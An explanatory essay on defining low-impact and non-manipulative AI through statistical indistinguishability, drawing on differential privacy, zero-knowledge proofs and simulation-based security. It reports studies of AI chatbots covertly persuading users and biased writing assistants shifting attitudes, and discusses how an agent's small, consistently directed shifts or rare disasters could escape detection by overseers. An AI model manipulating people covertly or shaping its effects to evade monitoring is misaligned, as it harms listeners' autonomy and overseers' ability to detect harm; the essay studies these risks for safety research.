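# Statistical indistinguishability as a definition of low-impact or non-manipulative AI

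## What does it mean for an AI's effects to be undetectable?

Two situations are statistically indistinguishable if no observer shown one of them can do better than guess which it is. Cryptographers and privacy researchers use this idea to define safety. For example, an encryption scheme counts as secure if an eavesdropper who sees a scrambled message cannot tell which of two original messages it hides. Some AI safety researchers have tried to apply the idea to AI. On this approach, an AI has little impact if the world with it running looks the same, apart from the task it carries out, as a world where it was never switched on, and it leaves people's decisions their own if those decisions would look the same without its influence.

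Three definitions from computer science use this kind of comparison. Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any output a database system publishes. Simulation-based security requires that someone could have fabricated everything an observer sees from permitted information alone, so the observer learns nothing else. Noninterference requires that changing one set of inputs, such as the contents of secret files, does not change a protected set of outputs, such as what appears on an outsider's screen. All three grew out of work on keeping secrets, and it is not obvious that they suit an agent that plans and acts.

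### Low impact and manipulation

A low-impact AI does its task without otherwise changing the world in important ways. *Low impact*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates this with the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broomsticks multiply and go on filling a cauldron that is already full. A low-impact AI would fill the cauldron while affecting everything else as little as it could. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) uses a puzzle in which an AI must put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate "and do nothing else", which is the part of the task that low-impact research studies.

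An alternative is to give the AI a list of harms to avoid, but according to the Arbital article, such a list has to specify which changes are bad and which parts of the world are important, and both depend on human values in ways that nobody knows how to write out in full. A list also omits whatever its writers failed to think of, and the omissions matter more as an AI gains the ability to affect new things. The hope is that "change little" has a simpler core than "change nothing for the worse", but nobody has shown this. Current practice relies on ordinary language. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's public rules for its models, expects agents to fill in missing details "while carefully controlling real-world side effects", and someone still has to interpret that phrase.

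The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) distinguishes manipulation from coercion and rational persuasion, and sorts most accounts of it by whether they treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which reports experiments at Google DeepMind, uses a working definition in which manipulation influences a person's decision by "deliberately circumventing or depreciating their capacity to reason". There is no agreed test for this, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. A two-world definition is appealing partly because it would not need a list of tactics such as guilt trips, flattery and false urgency. An analyst would only have to check whether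 people decided differently in the two worlds. This check cannot be the whole definition, because good advice also changes decisions.

### The guessing game

The comparison takes the form of a game. Someone secretly tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the AI runs; otherwise it stays off, and events follow the baseline world. An observer then receives a view, which is whatever part of the world or of a record of events they get to see. From this view, the observer guesses which world produced it. Cryptographers call any procedure for making this guess a distinguisher.

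Blind guessing wins half the time. The distinguishing advantage rescales the winning rate so that blind guessing scores 0 and certainty scores 1:

advantage = | 2 × Pr[right guess] − 1 |

Advantage is an absolute value because a distinguisher that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right. In *Indistinguishable Agents*, He, Hou and colleagues (2026) played the game with a shopping agent built on Qwen3-8B, a small language model. Their two worlds differed only in the customer's private circumstances. The distinguisher, a larger model from the same family, saw what the merchant could see and reached an advantage of 0.56, which means it guessed right 78% of the time.

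The advantage belongs to a particular distinguisher. To describe the worlds themselves, one needs the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in probability that the two worlds give to any event in the view. If P and Q are the distributions of the view in the two worlds,

TV(P, Q) = max over events E of | P(E) − Q(E) | = ½ Σ | P(x) − Q(x) |

where the sum runs over all possible views x. Suppose the customer's messages mention money trouble with probability 0.30 in one world and 0.12 in the other. The distance is then at least 0.18, and it may be larger, since some other event may separate the worlds better.

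*A short introduction to provable security in symmetric cryptography* (Karpman, 2023) proves that no distinguisher's advantage exceeds the total variation distance and that one distinguisher attains it. A distinguisher sorts the possible views into those for which it guesses the first world and those for which it guesses the second. Its advantage is the difference between the first group's probabilities in the two worlds. That difference is largest when the first group contains exactly the views that are more likely in the first world.

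For example, one coin is fair and another lands heads 60% of the time. After one toss, the best rule for telling which coin was used is to guess "biased" on heads, which gives an advantage of 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. After many tosses, the best rule is to guess "biased" if more than about 55% are heads.

| Tosses in the view | Best possible advantage | Right guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 55% |
| 10 | 0.26 | 63% |
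| 100 | 0.69 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 99.9% |

A small bias becomes easier to detect as an observer sees more data. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, shows that telling a fair coin from one with a small extra bias ε with 90% accuracy takes a number of tosses proportional to 1/ε², so a bias ten times smaller needs a hundred times as many tosses. If an AI talks to millions of people, a slant that nobody could find in one conversation may be plain in the company's logs. Whether the AI passes then depends on whether the definition applies to single conversations or to the logs. He and colleagues prove an upper limit on the observer's advantage that grows with the square root of the number of independent sessions. A designer who wants a guarantee over ten thousand sessions therefore has to make the difference in each one very small.

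### Limited distinguishers and later consequences

The best distinguisher in Karpman's proof is idealised. It needs complete knowledge of both distributions, and its running time may grow exponentially with the size of the view. Cryptographers often accept a weaker property, computational indistinguishability, which holds when no distinguisher with realistic computing power has more than a negligible advantage, even if one with unlimited computing power might.

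The gap between the two properties can be enormous. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that looks random. If it turns 128 bits into 256, it can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings. An unlimited distinguisher could compare a given string with the output of every seed, which would give it an advantage of at least 1 − 2⁻¹²⁸. But nobody can try 2¹²⁸ seeds, and if the generator is good, no feasible test does noticeably better than chance.

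The weaker property therefore depends on attackers' abilities, which change over time. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that tests of unreleased models had found flaws in some of the encryption methods the internet relies on. According to their statement, the flaws lie in the mathematics itself and "have always existed". The known attacks had improved while the algorithms stayed the same. Similarly, next year's analysts might find effects of an AI that today's analysts cannot, even if its behaviour has not changed. A capable AI may also be better at producing subtle effects than its overseers are at finding them. A definition built on weak distinguishers would then make the AI look safer than it is.

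What happens after the observer has seen the view is easier to deal with. Anything computed from a view, or caused only by it, cannot make the two worlds easier to tell apart than the view already did. If some further computation did make them easier to tell apart, the observer could carry it out herself and base her guess on the result, so the view would have been that revealing all along. Researchers call this the post-processing rule. (Against limited distinguishers it covers only those later steps that are themselves feasible to compute.)

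The rule is attractive for AI safety because the consequences of an action are hard to trace. Suppose an AI's only influence on the world is one written report, and the total variation distance between the distribution of its report and that of a human analyst's is 0.01. Then the probability of any decision by the reader, or of anything that follows from that decision, differs between the two worlds by at most 0.01, and nobody has to forecast those consequences. This bound applies only if the AI has no other influence on the world. The shopping agent in the experiment by He and colleagues reaches the merchant through search queries, viewed products, the cart and messages to the store's assistant. They prove that a training reward based on just one such channel can be exactly the same for a perfectly private agent and a completely leaky one.

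### Four choices

A definition of this kind must specify which two worlds to compare, what the observer sees, which distinguishers to consider, and how much difference to tolerate. These choices are fairly natural for privacy, but all four are harder for low impact. In the privacy case, He and colleagues compare two worlds that share a shopping task and differ only in facts the task does not need, such as a health condition. The observer sees everything that reaches a party with no right to those facts. They allow any distinguisher, because they limit the total variation distance, and they call the tolerance the privacy budget.

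According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), work on side effects typically sets a baseline, often one in which the AI takes no action, and penalises departures from it. Naiff and Goel review three possible baselines. If the baseline is the state of the world when the AI started, the AI has a reason to block changes that other people make. If it is a world in which the AI never acted, the AI has a reason to reverse its own past effects, including those that people have since come to rely on. If it is a world in which the AI stops acting from now on, the AI has neither incentive, but stopping can cause harm. A self-driving car that does nothing as it enters a bend will crash.

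Choosing what the observer can see is also a problem. As the Arbital article points out, even the twitch of a thumb has some minute effect on every atom it can reach, and in a chaotic system such as the weather, small disturbances soon become large ones. An observer who saw every atom could therefore tell almost any two worlds apart, whatever the AI did, and the definition would no longer separate harmless plans from catastrophic ones. A coarser view is the obvious remedy, but physical size is a poor guide to what it should include. Naiff and Goel describe an AI that works out that its actions will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing every human would displace trivially little mass in comparison. Somebody has to pick the features that people care about, so choosing the view depends on the same human values that made a list of harms so hard to write.

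An AI that plans ahead has to act as the distinguisher itself, because it must predict an action's effects before taking it. Its judgment of whether those effects are detectable is therefore only as reliable as its model of the world.

A tolerance of zero is physically impossible, and it would be undesirable anyway. If an AI's task is to paint people's cars pink, they should notice, and a cure for cancer should lower the death rate. Raising the tolerance to allow such effects would also allow equally large unwanted ones. The definition needs either explicit exemptions or a different baseline, such as a world in which a human crew painted the cars.

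### Two senses of "undetectable"

In the guessing game, an effect is undetectable if an analyst who can compare both worlds finds no difference between them. A safety definition would require this property. In everyday speech, an influence is undetectable if the person under it does not notice it. That is usually a bad sign, and some philosophers treat it as the distinguishing feature of manipulation. A person can miss an influence that the analyst would detect, because the person lives in only one of the worlds and has nothing to compare it with.

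In *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025), 2,582 people wrote about questions such as the death penalty, some of them with an AI assistant whose suggested sentence completions favored one side. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that people with the biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale, even if they had accepted none of its suggestions. Yet roughly three-quarters of those with AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". The researchers detected the effect by comparing groups, although most of the participants had missed it.

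Influence that people don't notice can be weaker than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that covertly argued against their position on universal basic income whenever the topic came up naturally. After eight weeks, these participants' attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations relative to users of an unmodified chatbot, with a confidence interval that touches zero. Their suspicion that the chatbot was trying to persuade them had risen slightly, by 0.128 standard deviations. A single conversation with an openly persuasive chatbot moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, and participants rated that chatbot 1.55 standard deviations more likely to be trying to persuade them.

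Velez and colleagues do not report distinguishing advantages, but the advantages can be calculated from these shifts if one assumes that attitudes follow a bell curve. The covert campaign then has an advantage of about 0.014 and the open conversation about 0.14. An analyst who saw one user's answers would correctly say 50.7% of the time whether that user had received the covert treatment. As with the coins, detecting a bias that small takes many observations, and the estimate is based on 2,566 respondents.

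An analyst can also miss manipulation that the target notices. If a customer sees through a manipulative sales pitch and ignores it, the attempt leaves no trace in her purchases. Akbulut and colleagues count such an attempt as a harm in itself, whatever its outcome, but an analyst would find it only by examining the conversation as well as the purchases.

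## What does differential privacy guarantee, and what would it promise about an AI?

Differential privacy applies the guessing game to databases. Suppose a hospital wants to publish useful statistics about its patients as a group, but each patient wants them to reveal nothing about her in particular. Differential privacy compares two databases that are identical except that her record is changed or missing in one of them. It requires every result the hospital might publish to be almost equally likely with either database, so including her record makes almost no difference to what the public sees.

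In the formal version, a database system M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two databases D and D′ that differ in one record, and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The probabilities come from M's random choices. Since D and D′ can swap places, no output can become much more or much less likely when one record changes. The parameter ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities to e^ε, which is close to 1 + ε for small ε, so ε = 0.1 allows a change of about 10%. The parameter δ (delta) allows a small additional difference. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) introduced the definition without δ, which another paper added the same year.

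The simplest system that meets the definition is randomized response, a technique much older than the definition itself. Social scientists who ask about illegal behaviour sometimes have each participant toss a coin in private. On tails, the participant answers truthfully. On heads, she tosses again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) uses this as its first example. A person who broke the law says "yes" with probability 3/4, and a person who did not says "yes" with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, and δ = 0.

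A "yes" therefore incriminates nobody, but the researcher can still estimate how common the behaviour is. If 300 of 1,000 participants broke the law, she should expect about 225 of them and 175 of the others to say "yes", or 400 in total. Doubling the fraction of "yes" answers and subtracting one half gives 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3, the true rate.

Operators of large databases usually add the noise to the published total instead. Dwork and colleagues show that a count is private at level ε if the system adds random noise with an average size of 1/ε. At ε = 0.1, the count is off by about ten people, whether the database covers a hundred patients or a million.

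### What an observer can detect

Suppose an observer sees the published output and tries to work out whether a particular patient's record was in the database. Her test has a false-positive rate α, which is how often it says "present" when the record is absent. Its power is how often it says "present" when the record is there. Applying the definition to the set of outputs that make her say "present" gives

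power ≤ e^ε × α + δ

With ε = 0.1, δ = 0 and a false-positive rate of 5%, the power is at most about 5.5%. An observer who ignored the output and said "present" at random 5% of the time would have a power of 5%. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) proves that this limit on power, together with a matching one for missed detections, is equivalent to the definition of differential privacy. When δ = 0, the two limits also cap the distinguishing advantage at (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which is 0.05 for ε = 0.1 and 0.5 for randomized response.

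Real systems often have a much larger ε. For the 2020 US Census, the Census Bureau reported ε = 19.61 with δ = 10⁻¹⁰ for the data used to redraw voting districts. Since e^19.61 is about 330 million, this pair puts almost no limit on an observer's power. Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, attribute the large ε to how the Bureau summarised its guarantee. The Bureau had proved a limit in a different mathematical form, and converting it into a single pair of ε and δ made the protection look much weaker than it was. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the original guarantee is as strict as ε = 4.25, which caps the power at about 70%. The US standards agency NIST now offers guidance on evaluating such claims in Near, Darais and colleagues' *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025).

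### Adding up

Two releases that are harmless separately may be harmful together. Dwork and Roth give the example of asking a medical database how many people have the sickle cell trait, and then how many people not named X have it. Each answer covers a large group, but subtracting the second from the first reveals whether X has the trait.

Under differential privacy's composition rule, if a system makes k releases and each is (ε, δ)-differentially private, then together they are (kε, kδ)-differentially private. This holds even if the questioner chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. But as Terada and colleagues note, each release has to meet its own guarantee for every possible sequence of earlier outputs, including unlikely ones.

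Simple addition is usually too pessimistic, because some releases happen to point towards the patient's record being present and others away from it. The "advanced" composition theorem takes advantage of this. At the price of a further slack δ̃, it replaces kε with

kε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2k ln(1/δ̃))

For small ε the second term dominates, and it grows with the square root of k. For 1,000 releases at ε = 0.01, simple addition gives 10, while advanced composition gives about 2.1 if one accepts a δ̃ of one in a billion.

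The protection weakens when several records change at once. A guarantee of ε for one person becomes kε for a group of k, and Dwork and Roth point out that the square-root saving does not apply here. The slack grows faster, from δ to k × e^((k−1)ε) × δ. Dwork and Roth consider the weaker protection for large groups desirable. If someone replaced every cancer patient in a survey with a healthy teenager, the published statistics should change.

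### Effects and inferences

A differentially private study can still reveal a lot about people. In the standard example, a study finds that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer who knows that a certain man smokes may then raise his premiums. Dwork and Roth hold that the study did not violate his privacy even if he took part, because it would almost certainly have reached the same conclusion without him. Dwork proved that no useful database can meet the stronger demand that nobody learn anything new about him. For example, someone who believed that everybody has two left feet would learn from a database that this man probably does not.

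*Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2019) explains this in terms of cause and correlation. In its example, Ada and her son Byron consider joining a survey about a genetic disease. Byron inherited genes from Ada, so his answer also carries information about her. Because both records bear on Ada's health, an observer may learn more about it than the ε for one record would suggest. Some researchers concluded from cases like this that differential privacy assumes people's records are independent.

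Tschantz and colleagues show that no such assumption is necessary if the question is what would happen if somebody changed only Ada's record. Byron's record would stay the same, and the probability of any published result would change by a factor of at most e^ε. Changing Ada's genes instead would affect the output through both records, and the limit would be a factor of e^(2ε). So the guarantee covers the effect of what Ada tells the survey, but not everything an observer might infer from correlations, or even the full effect of the facts she reports.

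Epidemiologists call this kind of measure relative risk. If smoking makes people twenty times as likely to develop a disease, the relative risk is 20. Under differential privacy with δ = 0, changing one record gives any published result a relative risk of at most e^ε. If ε is also 0, the record has no effect, which amounts to noninterference.

### An AI in place of the record

Nothing in this causal version is specific to databases. Tschantz and colleagues define a "bounded relative probability" for any cause X and any outcome Y, and a survey answer is just one possible X. They had privacy in mind, not AI agents. But one can test the analogy by letting X be the switch that turns an AI on. The condition then says that for every event,

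Pr[event with the AI on] ≤ e^ε × Pr[event with the AI off] + δ

The probability of a catastrophe can grow by at most a factor of e^ε, plus δ. Nobody has to list the catastrophes in advance, because the condition covers every event. The post-processing rule extends the condition to all later consequences, as long as the condition holds for everything through which the AI influences the world.

Dwork and Roth make a related argument about a survey participant's welfare. With δ = 0, participating changes her expected utility by a factor of at most e^ε, whatever she values, as long as her utilities are never negative. If we replace her record with an AI and set ε = 0.1, the same argument shows that the AI could not lower anyone's expected utility by more than about 9.5%. The cap applies to benefits too. If the chance of curing some disease this decade is 1% without the AI, the AI could raise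 it to at most about 1.1%.

The causal reading matters here as well. Suppose a hospital turns its AI on only when the wards are overcrowded. More patients die on days when the AI is on, even if it has no effect on anyone, so comparing those days with the others would be weak evidence of whether the condition holds. The hospital would have to switch the AI on and off at random, or find some other way to separate its effect from that of the crowding. A guarantee can also miss a real effect. If a rival company launches its own AI in response to the first one, a guarantee that covers only the first AI's outputs leaves out the effect the first launch has through the rival's AI, just as a limit on Ada's record leaves out the path through her son's record.

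### Rare disasters

Suppose a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance while the AI is off. With the AI on, each kind of guarantee allows at most the following probability.

| Guarantee | Highest probability allowed | About one in |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.1, δ = 0 | 0.0000011 | 900,000 |
| ε = 0.1, δ = 0.001 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| Total variation distance of 0.01 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 1,000 actions at ε = 0.1 each, δ = 0 | 0.056 | 18 |

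A purely multiplicative limit keeps a rare event rare, but an additive limit, such as δ or the total variation distance, allows the same absolute increase in probability for every event. Adding 0.01 to the probability that a coin lands heads hardly matters, but adding it to a one-in-a-million risk of disaster makes the disaster about 10,000 times as likely.

The total variation limit in the table is stricter for common events. It allows an event with a 50% chance to rise to 51%, while ε = 0.1 allows it to rise to almost 55%. The ε limit is stricter for events with a baseline probability below about 9.5%. Which limit is safer therefore depends on whether one worries about many small changes to everyday life or about a few terrible events.

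Dwork and colleagues chose a ratio over total variation distance for a similar reason. They consider a system that picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's full record. Changing any one record alters the distribution of outputs by a total variation distance of 1/n. For a database of 10,000 people that is only 0.0001, even though the system exposes someone every time it runs. The system fails under a limit on ratios, because it has some chance of publishing a person's true record if that record is in the database and no chance if a different record has replaced it.

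An AI could have the same defect if it acted exactly like its human predecessor 99.9% of the time and otherwise caused a disaster that could never have happened under the predecessor. The total variation distance would be 0.001, and an observer who watched one randomly chosen run would almost always see nothing unusual. This AI would pass with δ = 0.001, but with δ = 0 it would fail for every ε, because the disaster had zero probability under the predecessor and no multiple of zero reaches 0.001.

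Terada and colleagues describe the equivalent problem in privacy as "catastrophic failure", which means that some test sometimes identifies the database and never gives a false positive. They point out that a single (ε, δ) pair with δ above zero cannot alone rule this out. Dwork and Roth warn that a δ of about one divided by the number of records is "very dangerous" for the same reason, and recommend far smaller values. For an AI, δ would have to be far below the baseline probability of the rarest disaster that anyone wants to prevent, so someone would have to estimate that probability. Quantilizers, which are agents that sample from the best-scoring fraction of a trusted distribution of actions, avoid δ by capping the factor by which any action's probability can increase.

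In practice, though, observation cannot confirm the multiplicative limit for rare events. Checking that a one-in-a-million disaster has not become 10% more likely would take hundreds of millions of trials. Privacy researchers don't need these trials, because they can calculate the ratio from the known distribution of the noise they add. An AI developer would likewise have to derive the guarantee from how the system chooses its outputs.

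### Many actions and many AIs

The last row of the table, for 1,000 actions at ε = 0.1 each, is the most discouraging. Simple addition gives a total ε of 100, and e^100 is about 10⁴³, so the limit no longer restricts anything. Advanced composition reduces the total to about 31, which is still far too large to help with a one-in-a-million risk. Both theorems give only upper limits, so the actual guarantee could be stronger. Kairouz and colleagues found the exact worst case, which for these numbers lets the probability rise from one in a million to roughly 5.6%.

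In the worst case, the AI shifts every step slightly in the same direction. Suppose each of 1,000 steps goes the dangerous way with probability 47.5% when the AI is off and 52.5% when it is on, and the disaster happens if more than about 550 steps go that way. An observer who saw only one step would guess correctly whether the AI was on just 52.5% of the time, but the small shifts add up over all the steps. An agent carrying out a plan is likely to produce such steps because it chooses each of them to serve the same end.

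A designer can allow for this by setting a much stricter limit on each action. To keep the total at ε = 0.1 over 1,000 actions, simple addition requires ε = 0.0001 for each action. Advanced composition allows about 0.0005, with an extra δ of one in a billion. An agent that takes a million actions would need a far smaller ε for each. The designer also has to know the number of actions beforehand, or keep a running total of ε and stop the agent when the total reaches the limit.

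The guarantee weakens more with many AIs than with one AI that acts many times, because the rule for groups applies. Suppose a hundred companies each run an AI, and each AI meets the condition with ε = 0.1 whichever of the others are running. A regulator who certified the companies one at a time would find nothing wrong with any of them. But compared with a world in which all hundred AIs are off, the probability of an outcome could rise by a factor of up to e^10, or about 22,000. A one-in-a-million disaster could then have a probability of 2.2%. If each AI also had a δ of 10⁻¹⁰, the limit would rise by about another 0.0002, which is 200 times the original risk.

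### A listener's data in place of the record

Differential privacy can be applied to manipulation by keeping a person's data as the record and changing the output to what an AI tells people. The record is then everything the AI knows about one listener, and the output includes what it tells him. With a small ε, the AI would say almost the same things to him if his data were different. It could not look up that he had recently lost his job and adjust its sales pitch accordingly. This is again a test of the analogy, but the idea behind it has informal precedents. In a short note on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site, Adele Lopez suggests that an AI violates a person's autonomy if it uses too detailed a model of them. The forum post *Is AI Safety dropping the ball on privacy?* argues that more data about someone allows a better simulation of them, which makes them easier to manipulate,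 but it describes differential privacy as unlikely to help.

That doubt is reasonable, because the guarantee restricts targeting but not broadcasting. An AI that sends the same false and frightening message to ten million people uses no listener's data, so it satisfies the guarantee perfectly, with ε = 0.

How much that matters depends on how much of an AI's persuasive power comes from targeting. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to change the political opinions of 76,977 people in Britain. In some conditions the models had information about participants, such as their initial attitudes and reasons for them, and sometimes their age, gender and party. This personalization added 0.43 percentage points to the shift in opinion on average, and never more than one point. Telling the models to argue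 with facts and evidence had a larger effect, raising the average shift from 8.3 points to 10.6.

Other results are less clear. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalized appeals raised more money for charity than generic ones in one study but not in another. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) also describes the wider evidence as mixed, and cites a study in which GPT-4 argued more persuasively than human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent. Targeting may well become more effective as models improve or get richer data. But limiting personal data would not remove other sources of persuasive power. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), models beat professional canvassers and champion debaters mainly by producing more information faster. When the researchers slowed the AI to human speed and limited its messages to human length,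 coached experts could match it.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as a listener's data. If it is only the profile that a company holds on him, the AI may still adapt to whatever he says during the conversation. If it also includes what he says, the AI has to give nearly the same replies whatever he asks, so it can hardly hold a conversation. An experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests that even this stricter version would leave most of the AI's influence in place. Some participants read a fixed 200-word message written by an AI instead of talking to one. Conversations were 41% more persuasive than the fixed message with GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5, so the message kept about 71% of the effect in the first case and 66% in the second.

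The guarantee also doesn't stop an AI from learning how to persuade people in general. A commenter on the forum post, who had worked on ad targeting, argues that most people fall into groups and that a strategy tailored to the group is enough to manipulate its members. An AI can learn what frightens recently retired men from other people's data, just as an insurer can learn what smoking does. Tschantz and colleagues mention a model that predicts sexual orientation from a photograph of someone's face. Even if its makers had trained it with differential privacy, anyone could still apply it to a person who never took part in the study.

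A small ε for each listener also allows an AI to tailor messages to large groups. With ε = 0.1 per person, the combined data of a hundred people can change the probability of a message by a factor of up to about 22,000. An AI could therefore send a town the message its residents as a whole were most likely to fall for.

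## What is simulation-based security, and could it define non-manipulative advice?

Differential privacy limits how much an AI's words can depend on one listener's data, but not how those words can affect him. Under simulation-based security, a message reveals nothing beyond the permitted information if someone could have produced it from that information alone. By a similar standard, advice would be non-manipulative if the listener could have reached the same beliefs and choices from permitted facts alone.

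Cryptographers developed the idea to define what it means for encryption to hide a message. Goldwasser and Micali (1984) pointed out in *Probabilistic Encryption* that a scheme can make a message hard to recover and still reveal part of it. For example, leaking a card's suit would ruin a game of poker played over the telephone with encrypted cards. If anyone can encrypt and the same message always has the same encrypted form, the scheme leaks something, because an eavesdropper can encrypt a guess and compare. Goldwasser and Micali's scheme uses randomness when encrypting, so every message has many possible encrypted forms.

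A definition of secure encryption has to allow for what an eavesdropper already knows about the message. Lindell (2017), in *How To Simulate It*, gives the example of an eavesdropper who knows beforehand that the message is in English. Goldwasser and Micali's definition, semantic security, therefore compares her with someone who has the same background knowledge but never sees the encrypted message. In Lindell's version, this other person also knows the message's length. The encryption scheme is secure if the other person can work out anything about the message that the eavesdropper can feasibly work out, with almost the same probability.

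To prove that a scheme meets this definition, a cryptographer describes a simulator. Suppose an eavesdropper has a program that extracts information from encrypted messages. The simulator picks its own key, encrypts a string of zeros of the right length, and runs her program on the result. If the program did noticeably worse on the encrypted zeros than on the real encrypted message, it could be used to tell the two apart, which no feasible program can do when the scheme is good. So the eavesdropper can learn about as much without the real encrypted message.

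### The colour-blind friend

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff applied the same reasoning to proofs in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1989). A proof usually conveys more than the truth of its conclusion. For example, the obvious way to prove a puzzle has a solution is to show the solution. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. By their criterion, everything the verifier sees should be something he "could have computed for himself" once he knows the statement is true.

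Suppose Nora has a red ball and a green ball that are identical except for colour. Her colour-blind friend Tom doubts that they differ, and she wants to convince him without revealing which is which. Tom holds both balls behind his back, shows her one, hides it again and tosses a coin. On heads he shows her the other ball, and on tails he shows her the same one. Nora then says whether he switched. If the balls had the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million, so 20 correct answers convince Tom.

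To show that he has learned nothing else, we write a program that produces a record of the game without access to Nora or the balls. The program is given only the fact he is allowed to learn, which is that the colours differ.

1. Toss a coin to decide whether Tom switches, and write the result down as his move.
2. Write down the matching answer for Nora, since she is always right if the colours differ.
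3. Repeat until the record has 20 rounds.

In each round of the real game, Tom switches with probability 1/2, and Nora correctly says whether he did. The program produces the same two outcomes with the same probabilities. Over 20 rounds, each of the 2²⁰ possible records has probability 2⁻²⁰ in both cases, so the total variation distance between the real and simulated distributions is zero. (If Tom also records which hand held the ball he showed first, the program tosses another coin for that.) Tom could have written such a record without Nora, so he cannot have learned from it which ball is red.

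Anyone can fake a record of the game by having the program write both sides. The game still convinces Tom because he made each choice in secret before Nora answered. A video of it would not convince a stranger, because Nora and Tom could have agreed on the moves beforehand.

The argument assumes that Tom follows the rules. Suppose he secretly brings a third ball, whose colour he doesn't know, and shows it after one of the original two. He now learns from Nora's answer whether the colours match. The simulator can't write that answer, because it doesn't follow from the fact that the original balls differ. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the same problem in a proof about numbers, where a verifier who cheats by submitting the number 42 may learn something about it that he could not feasibly compute. Their definition therefore requires a simulator for every feasible verifier, including those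 who cheat, and they construct a more elaborate proof that meets it.

### Ideal worlds

Many tasks, such as auctions and elections, must reveal something to the participants. For these tasks, cryptographers compare the real protocol with an ideal world in which participants give their inputs to a trusted party, who computes the results and returns each one's prescribed output. The protocol is secure if an attacker can do no damage in the real world that he couldn't also do in the ideal one. Canetti (2001), in *Universally Composable Security*, traces this approach to work by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson in 1987 and describes the ideal process as a "formal specification" of what the task requires.

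Early definitions considered one protocol running alone. According to Canetti, some natural protocols that satisfy them become insecure when just two copies run at the same time and an attacker coordinates between them. Canetti's definition adds an "environment", which stands for everything outside the protocol, including other protocols and human users. The environment supplies inputs, exchanges messages with the attacker throughout, and finally guesses whether it has been interacting with the real protocol or the trusted party.

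Canetti proves that if no feasible environment can distinguish the protocol from the trusted party, the protocol can replace it inside any larger system with essentially the same effect. This universal composition theorem holds even if many copies run at once in a system the designers did not foresee. The result is much more encouraging than differential privacy, under which a thousand actions at ε = 0.1 left almost no guarantee. Small differences add up here too, but each is negligible, so the total stays negligible over any feasible number of uses. An AI adviser with this kind of guarantee could be certified once and then work alongside any number of others. But cryptographers get such tiny differences from mathematical problems they believe are hard, and advice has no obvious equivalent.

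### A test for advice

The natural way to apply simulation to advice is to call advice non-manipulative if a simulator given only permitted facts could produce the listener's resulting beliefs and choices. The simulator also receives the listener's prior beliefs, just as the person in semantic security who never sees the encrypted message has the eavesdropper's background knowledge. A search found no published definition of this kind, so this one was constructed here to test the analogy.

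Taken literally, the definition is far too weak. The simulator can do any feasible computation with the permitted facts, so it can run a copy of the AI on them, have the copy write the most misleading speech they allow, and calculate how the listener would react. Its output then matches what really happens, so the definition permits the manipulation. Zero knowledge guarantees that Tom *could* have produced the record himself, which is enough to show that no secret leaked. But manipulation depends on whether the listener *would* have made the same decision without the AI's influence.

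To fix this, the definition has to specify how the facts reach the listener. Suppose in the ideal world a trusted party gives him the permitted facts in a prescribed form, and he draws his own conclusions. The AI's advice passes if the distribution of his beliefs and choices is almost the same as in that world.

Consider a man who has tested positive for a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The test detects every case, but it also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. In a group of 1,000 people it picks out the one who is ill and about 50 who are not, so his chance of being ill is about 2%. An AI might advise him in any of these ways:

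- **Plain answer:** He asks how often healthy people test positive, and the AI says 5%.
- **Selected facts:** He asks how likely he is to be ill. The AI replies that the test never misses a case and clears 95% of healthy people. Both statements are true, but the AI leaves out how rare the disease is. He concludes that he is 95% likely to be ill and books an operation.
- **Teacher's argument:** He asks how likely he is to be ill, and the AI takes him through the whole calculation. He finds it hard to follow, but eventually accepts the figure of 2% and cancels the operation.

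Suppose also that if he saw all the figures without an explanation, he would guess 50%. The verdicts then depend on the ideal world.

| What the trusted party gives him | Plain answer | Selected facts | Teacher's argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any true statements the AI selects | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Every figure relevant to his question, as a bare list | Passes | Fails | Fails |
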